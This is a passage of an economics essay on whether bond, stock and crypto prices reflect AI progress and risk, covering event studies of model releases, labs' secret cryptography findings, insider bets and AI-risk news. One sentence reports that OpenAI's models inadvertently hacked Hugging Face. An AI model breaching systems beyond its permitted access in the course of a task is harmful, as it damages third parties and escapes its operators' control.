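Interpretations of the fall in yields differ. A post on Andrews and Farboodi's study on the economics blog Marginal Revolution answered the question in its title, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", with "No". Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may well take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise AI news should not affect government bonds. Disappointment with the technology probably doesn't explain the fall, which was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

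Investors may have expected AI to make people poorer than they would otherwise be. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, one typical investor represents the whole economy, and each release reduces expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.47 points, which is most of a typical 2% growth rate. Such a large drop in expected growth is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

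Yields would also fall if investors came to think extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. For this to explain the whole effect, the yearly chance they assign to such an outcome would have to fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. Unless it rose again between releases, it must have started at 2.93% or higher. That is an extreme expectation, since a 2.93% chance each year amounts to about 45% over 20 years. It would also be strange for investors to find these outcomes less likely just as general AI seemed to be getting closer.

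Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless to their owners after human extinction or once money no longer matters. If the chance of such an outcome falls, both prices should therefore rise by the same percentage. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term ordinary bonds rose by more than inflation-linked ones, so a change in that chance cannot be the only cause. The difference, which was only marginally significant, also suggests that investors came to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

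Other explanations depend on who receives the gains from AI. Yields could fall if worried workers save more, as in Maresca's later model, or if rich households do, as in Caballero's. But if AI news had made shareholders much richer, the S&P 500 should have risen around the good-news releases, and it did not reliably do so. The gains may have gone to owners of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded in those years.

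The most optimistic explanation for falling yields is that AI makes government debt safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economist Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue that Treasury bondholders are in effect betting on productivity, because faster growth raises tax revenue. According to Blockworks, Lustig thinks falling yields may be what one should see if investors are "revising growth expectations modestly upward".

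If this were the main cause, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields might also have widened around good-news releases, but it did not. However, a government can also reduce the real burden of its debt through inflation, which default insurance does not cover. Less fear of inflation would be consistent with ordinary bonds gaining more than inflation-linked ones, though it wouldn't explain why inflation-linked yields fell too.

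PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* combines two of these ideas. PIMCO, a large bond investor, expects AI to lower real interest rates for some years because people will save more out of caution and public finances will improve, even if AI eventually speeds up growth.

None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of releases.

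### The opposite result for open-weight models

The four companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep the weights of their flagship models secret. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anyone can download, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Björkegren's sample has 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

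| Change in 30-year yields after release | Ordinary bonds | Inflation-linked bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | fell 13–18 basis points | fell 7–10 basis points |
| Open models | rose 11–15 basis points | rose 7–9 basis points |

The difference between open and closed releases was statistically significant for both kinds of bond. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some checks Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields.

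The effects of closed and open releases mostly cancel out. The midpoints for ordinary bonds add up to a fall of about 3.7 percentage points in the 30-year yield across the 24 closed releases and a rise of about 3 points across the 23 open ones, for a net fall of about 0.7 points. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average effect was not statistically different from zero. The closed releases alone would have suggested that AI news was pushing yields down strongly.

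Yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed model releases, although the two kinds of model use much the same technology. A theory in which better AI always lowers yields therefore cannot be complete. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would raise yields. Investors may also expect open models to spread AI's benefits more widely, or to be more dangerous.

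Björkegren checked whether other differences between the models could explain the result. A model's quality, its distance from the best model of the time, and the country that produced an open model made no consistent difference. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which is central to Andrews and Farboodi's later results, made no consistent difference either. Part of the disagreement may come from mixing open and closed models. Among closed models, Björkegren's estimates point to larger falls in yields when the forecast moved to an earlier date, but they are very imprecise.

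In a similar extension, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast date closer, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The estimated effect of AI news on yields therefore depends heavily on which releases one counts. The difference between open and closed models could be due to chance or to different release schedules.

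### The fall in yields of 15 October 2026

Yields were high at the start of October 2026. *Rising bond yields rattle markets worldwide and overshadow hopes for AI stocks* (Choe, 2026) mentions inflation, oil prices, a solid American economy and heavy government borrowing. On 15 October, the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.19% to 5.10% and the 30-year yield from 5.57% to 5.48% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Treasury's 10-Year and 30-Year Yields Fall 9 Basis Points*, 2026). That one-day fall was almost as large as the average that Andrews and Farboodi measured over several weeks.

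In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) attributes the drop in yields to doubts about whether the AI investment boom can last, since economic growth would slow if the boom did. Bonds of the heavily indebted cloud firm CoreWeave had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, but projected only $3.6 trillion.

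Two reports that week had shown higher inflation than expected, which would normally push yields up, so the fall in yields is less likely to have been an ordinary reaction to economic data. The timing on the previous day also points to AI. Yields rose after the first inflation report, then fell almost all the way back as fear about CoreWeave spread, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press. The agency describes a similar fall on 8 October, after reports that OpenAI's revenue guidance was $20 billion below what the market had expected.

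The AI scare could have lowered yields without changing anyone's view of long-run growth. Xinhua Finance attributes the fall on the 15th to investors who sold AI shares and moved into safe assets. EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that funds reduced their bets against Treasury bonds during the week. This required them to buy Treasury futures, which would have pushed yields down further.

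Less borrowing by AI companies could have the same effect. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), the fund manager Thomas Urano compares their spending to a government stimulus programme. If that spending helped raise yields, a threat to it should lower them. But MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI companies' bonds compete less with Treasuries as they become riskier. CoreWeave's bonds, some of which yielded more than 15%, were a poor substitute for government debt.

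An AI scare is therefore a plausible main cause, but the news was about debts and revenue, not what AI systems can do. Yields fell on this bad financial news, as they had around good technical news in Andrews and Farboodi's sample. Both findings can hold, since a better model doesn't guarantee that data centres will pay for themselves. But together they mean that nobody can tell from a fall in yields alone whether investors have become more or less optimistic about AI.

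The range of bonds affected is also evidence against a change in AI timelines as the explanation. Xinhua Finance reports that the two-year yield fell by about 6 basis points on the 15th, compared with 9 for the ten-year and 30-year yields. If investors had changed only their expectations for the 2040s, the two-year yield should hardly have moved.

The pattern was even clearer a week later, on 22 October, when the two-year yield fell by 16 basis points, the ten-year by 17 and the 30-year by only 13, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Falls Below 5% as Tech Stocks Slide* (2026). MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) quotes Robert Tipp, a bond manager, who blamed escalation in the Middle East and France's problems as well as doubts about AI.

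## AI information that prices may never register

Investors underreact to a fact only if they could have known it and profited by trading on it. Much important information about AI does not meet that condition. A lab may keep a discovery secret, its shares may not be publicly traded, or the consequences may fall on people who own no shares in it. Paying closer attention would not help investors price such information.

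### Discoveries that labs keep to themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government but have restricted access to the findings and have not published their methods, the exact dates or the names of the algorithms.

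Most investors first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to change their encryption. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with cryptographic signatures, fell by more than 5.5% within four and a half hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reports that it dropped as low as $51,000 the next day, down 14% from more than $59,000 the day before. By 5 December it was near $43,300, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

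Investors therefore reacted within hours of the warning. Before the warning, people at two companies and in the government knew something that might affect bitcoin's value, and nobody else could have learned it by studying harder. Investors still can't price it properly, because the companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect the type of mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Bitcoin could lose nearly all its value if the weaknesses do affect it and developers can't replace the signatures in time, but otherwise much of the fall may have been unwarranted.

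Some of the fall may have had other causes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026) cites $1.8 billion of forced sales, which happen when traders who bought with borrowed money can't cover their losses. Investors had withdrawn a record $6.2 billion from bitcoin funds in November. Those withdrawals could reflect a leak, ordinary selling, or the public rumours about AI and encryption that month.

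Outsiders did have clues. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. An attentive investor could have concluded by August that AI was getting good at breaking codes, and sold some bitcoin. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. So part of December's fall may have been investors reacting late to public information.

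But neither publication revealed a flaw in the signatures that bitcoin uses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase pointed out that the November publication did not affect these signatures (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). The clues supported a general forecast that AI would find more weaknesses, but no one could learn from them what the labs had already found.

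### Leaks through spending, hiring and bets

A company's behaviour can reveal some of what it knows. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to new encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If they had hurried a supplier before the announcement, the supplier might have guessed that something was wrong, but not what. Similarly, a lab that recruits cryptographers shows only that it is interested in cryptography, because it usually recruits them before it knows what they will find. A large order for chips may mean that a lab has made a breakthrough or that it fears a rival has.

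Insiders' bets can be more direct. In December 2025, a few accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI has since fired an employee for trading on confidential information in prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* also reports that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023.

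Some of these bettors may have been lucky, since many people guess release dates and a few will be right. Even a leaked date reveals little about what the model can do. The threat of prosecution also discourages larger bets. US authorities have charged a Google engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket from inside information about users' searches, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). If authorities enforce insider-trading rules more effectively, less of the labs' private knowledge will reach prices.

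### Companies whose shares did not trade

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Until then, most people who expected its models to succeed could not easily buy a stake, and those who thought the company overvalued had no practical way to bet against it. Private shares can be sold, but PitchBook's *When Access to VC Becomes a Liability* (2026) explains that the company must approve each transfer, and that start-ups often buy the shares themselves or block the sale. Demand exceeded supply, and Javier Avalos, who runs the private-share platform Caplight, told Fortune (2026) he had seen about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic since the beginning of April.

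Outsiders could buy listed funds that held private AI shares, but the funds' prices were a very poor guide to what those shares were worth. One fund, VCX, owned assets worth $18.26 per share. According to Morningstar's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*, its price peaked at $575, so someone who invested $100 at the peak got about $3 of assets. The price then fell 45%. If Anthropic made up a fifth of such a fund and doubled in value while the ratio of the fund's price to its assets halved, the fund's assets would grow by 20%, but its share price would fall by 40%.

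Other listed companies had the opposite problem, because Anthropic was only part of what they owned. Financial Samurai's *How To Invest In Anthropic Before The IPO* discusses Amazon and the Korean phone company SK Telecom, which both held stakes in Anthropic. Anyone who bought SK Telecom for its Anthropic shares was also betting on Korean phone contracts and the won.

Private prices still carried some information. Professional investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single fundraising round, presumably after studying figures that the public could not see. But the market had no daily public price and no short sellers to push it down, so a researcher would have had little data to test whether prices were slow to reflect Anthropic's progress before November 2026.

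### What Anthropic's share price can reveal

Economists can now run event studies on Anthropic's model releases, results and accidents. They will need years of returns to test for slow drift, but the shares had been trading for only a few weeks by early December.

The price of a stake in Anthropic is limited evidence about AI timelines, because it depends on both the chance of transformative AI and the share of the gains that Anthropic's owners would keep. In this invented example, all values are in today's money.

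| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | Value of a share if it arrives | Value of a share if it doesn't | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $80 | $80 |
| 20% | $300 | $25 | $80 |
| 60% | $100 | $50 | $80 |

Investors in the last row think transformative AI is likely but expect competitors, taxes or the government to take most of the profit. A rise in the price from $80 to $100 would be just as ambiguous, because investors might have come to expect transformative AI sooner, or they might have decided that Anthropic would beat OpenAI.

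### Shen's study of AI-risk news

Safety research is mostly public, so secrecy is less of an obstacle to pricing it. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether investors earn a higher return on shares exposed to news about AI risks. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk or uncertainty, and used software to sort their vocabulary into 18 topics. Shen dropped four topics that rarely concerned harm from AI and compared the other 14 with the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms. The topics matched only four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

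For each of the four categories, Shen measured unexpected changes in the amount of news and estimated how each company's shares had responded to them over the previous three months. Shen then compared the fifth of shares that had responded most positively with the fifth that had responded most negatively. For misinformation, the first group returned about 0.5% a month more than the second, after adjustment for standard risk factors. The other three categories showed no reliable difference.

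The misinformation result may reflect news about AI policy more than false information. Shen built the measure from part of a single topic covering elections, government policy and AI regulation. The measure peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders on AI. Shen therefore interprets a rise as news that makes AI policy clearer. Shares that gain from clearer rules offer little protection when the rules are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

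The statistical evidence is mixed. The misinformation effect was significant in all 30 regressions that included all four categories, but only 24 of 75 comparisons between the top and bottom fifths were significant even at the loose 10% level. In the month after Shen sorted the companies, the gap in sensitivity between the two groups was also only about a twentieth of what it had been, so people who held these shares had little of the exposure that is supposed to explain the extra return.

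This test compares shares with one another, so even a flawless version would not measure the chance of a catastrophe that would hit every company equally. If an accident raised the chance of human extinction from 1% to 2%, every share should lose about 1% of its value, and the test would find no difference between them. A smaller disaster would hurt some companies more than others, so the test might detect investors' fear of one. But none of Shen's topics matched the category for AI safety and system failures, so Shen had no measure of such news to test.

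Investors may be accounting for a risk even if they don't earn a higher return for bearing it. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of paying $1 billion in damages. Attentive investors will immediately value it at $100 million less, and its returns will be normal from then on. As Shen notes, investors can protect themselves from a loss at one company by owning many, so they don't need a higher return for bearing that risk.

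### Share prices after AI accidents

Price changes on the day of an accident would be more direct evidence, but in 2026 some of the companies responsible had no public share price. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Researchers cannot run an event study on OpenAI's shares for either date.

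If the shares had been trading, their reaction might still have been hard to interpret, because a dangerous ability is often a valuable one. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model at a "critical" level in cybersecurity and planned to limit the model's most powerful abilities to trusted testers at first. The rating is a warning to governments, but it is also evidence for investors that the company has a very capable product. If a company's shares rose on such news, investors might have overlooked the danger, or they might have judged it correctly and expected sales to outweigh the cost of the restrictions.

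Investors do react to safety findings that create winners and losers among listed companies. After the NSA's warning in December, cybersecurity shares rose, while shares fell in Coinbase and Strategy (which holds a large amount of bitcoin) (Scott, 2026, *NSA Quantum Warning Sparks Cybersecurity Surge As Bitcoin (BTC), Coinbase (NASDAQ*). The gains reflect how much customers may spend on protection, which can be far less than the harm they would suffer without it.

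### Outcomes that pay shareholders nothing

A share is a claim on a company's profits, so its price should leave out any benefit or harm that doesn't affect those profits. For example, DeepSeek had no share price that could reflect the benefits of its R1 model to users, and the most visible effect on the stock market was NVIDIA's loss. An investor who judged R1's value to the world from share prices that day would have wrongly concluded that it did more harm than good.

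Harm to outsiders is similar. If criminals used the cryptographic weaknesses to empty bank accounts, the banks and their customers would bear the losses. The lab whose model found the weaknesses would lose money only if a court, a regulator or its own customers made it pay.

In the extreme case of human extinction, share prices would barely reflect a change in the risk even if investors made no mistakes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Its shares would be worth about 1% more, or $10 billion, because it would be slightly more likely to earn its future profits. The same reduction would save about 80 million lives on average, so the company's value would rise by only about $125 per life saved. As in the bond market, investors may also see no point in betting on extinction.

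Prices could still reflect the harm that AI companies do to other businesses. Large investors own shares in nearly every company, so a pension fund that owns both an AI lab and the banks the lab might harm has a reason to care about the damage. Laws can also turn harm to others into a cost for shareholders, and if Shen's interpretation is right, investors already follow AI policy. Both arguments are much weaker for harm to people who own no shares, and in an extinction there would be no court to award damages.

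### Empty claims about AI

Investors can also price AI progress that never happened. Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", and Shen lists enforcement against it among the events behind the peaks in misinformation news. In January 2025, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, but most orders still required human help.

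The case establishes that the claim was false, but not that it raised the share price. Better evidence of such an effect comes from the internet boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examines companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online.

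Companies that had little to do with the internet gained as much from a new name as internet companies did. A change of strategy signaled by the name might justify part of the rise, but it doesn't explain these equal gains well. If investors treat AI claims the same way, a company with a fashionable story could gain more from a press release than a lab's backers gain from a real discovery that the lab has to keep secret.
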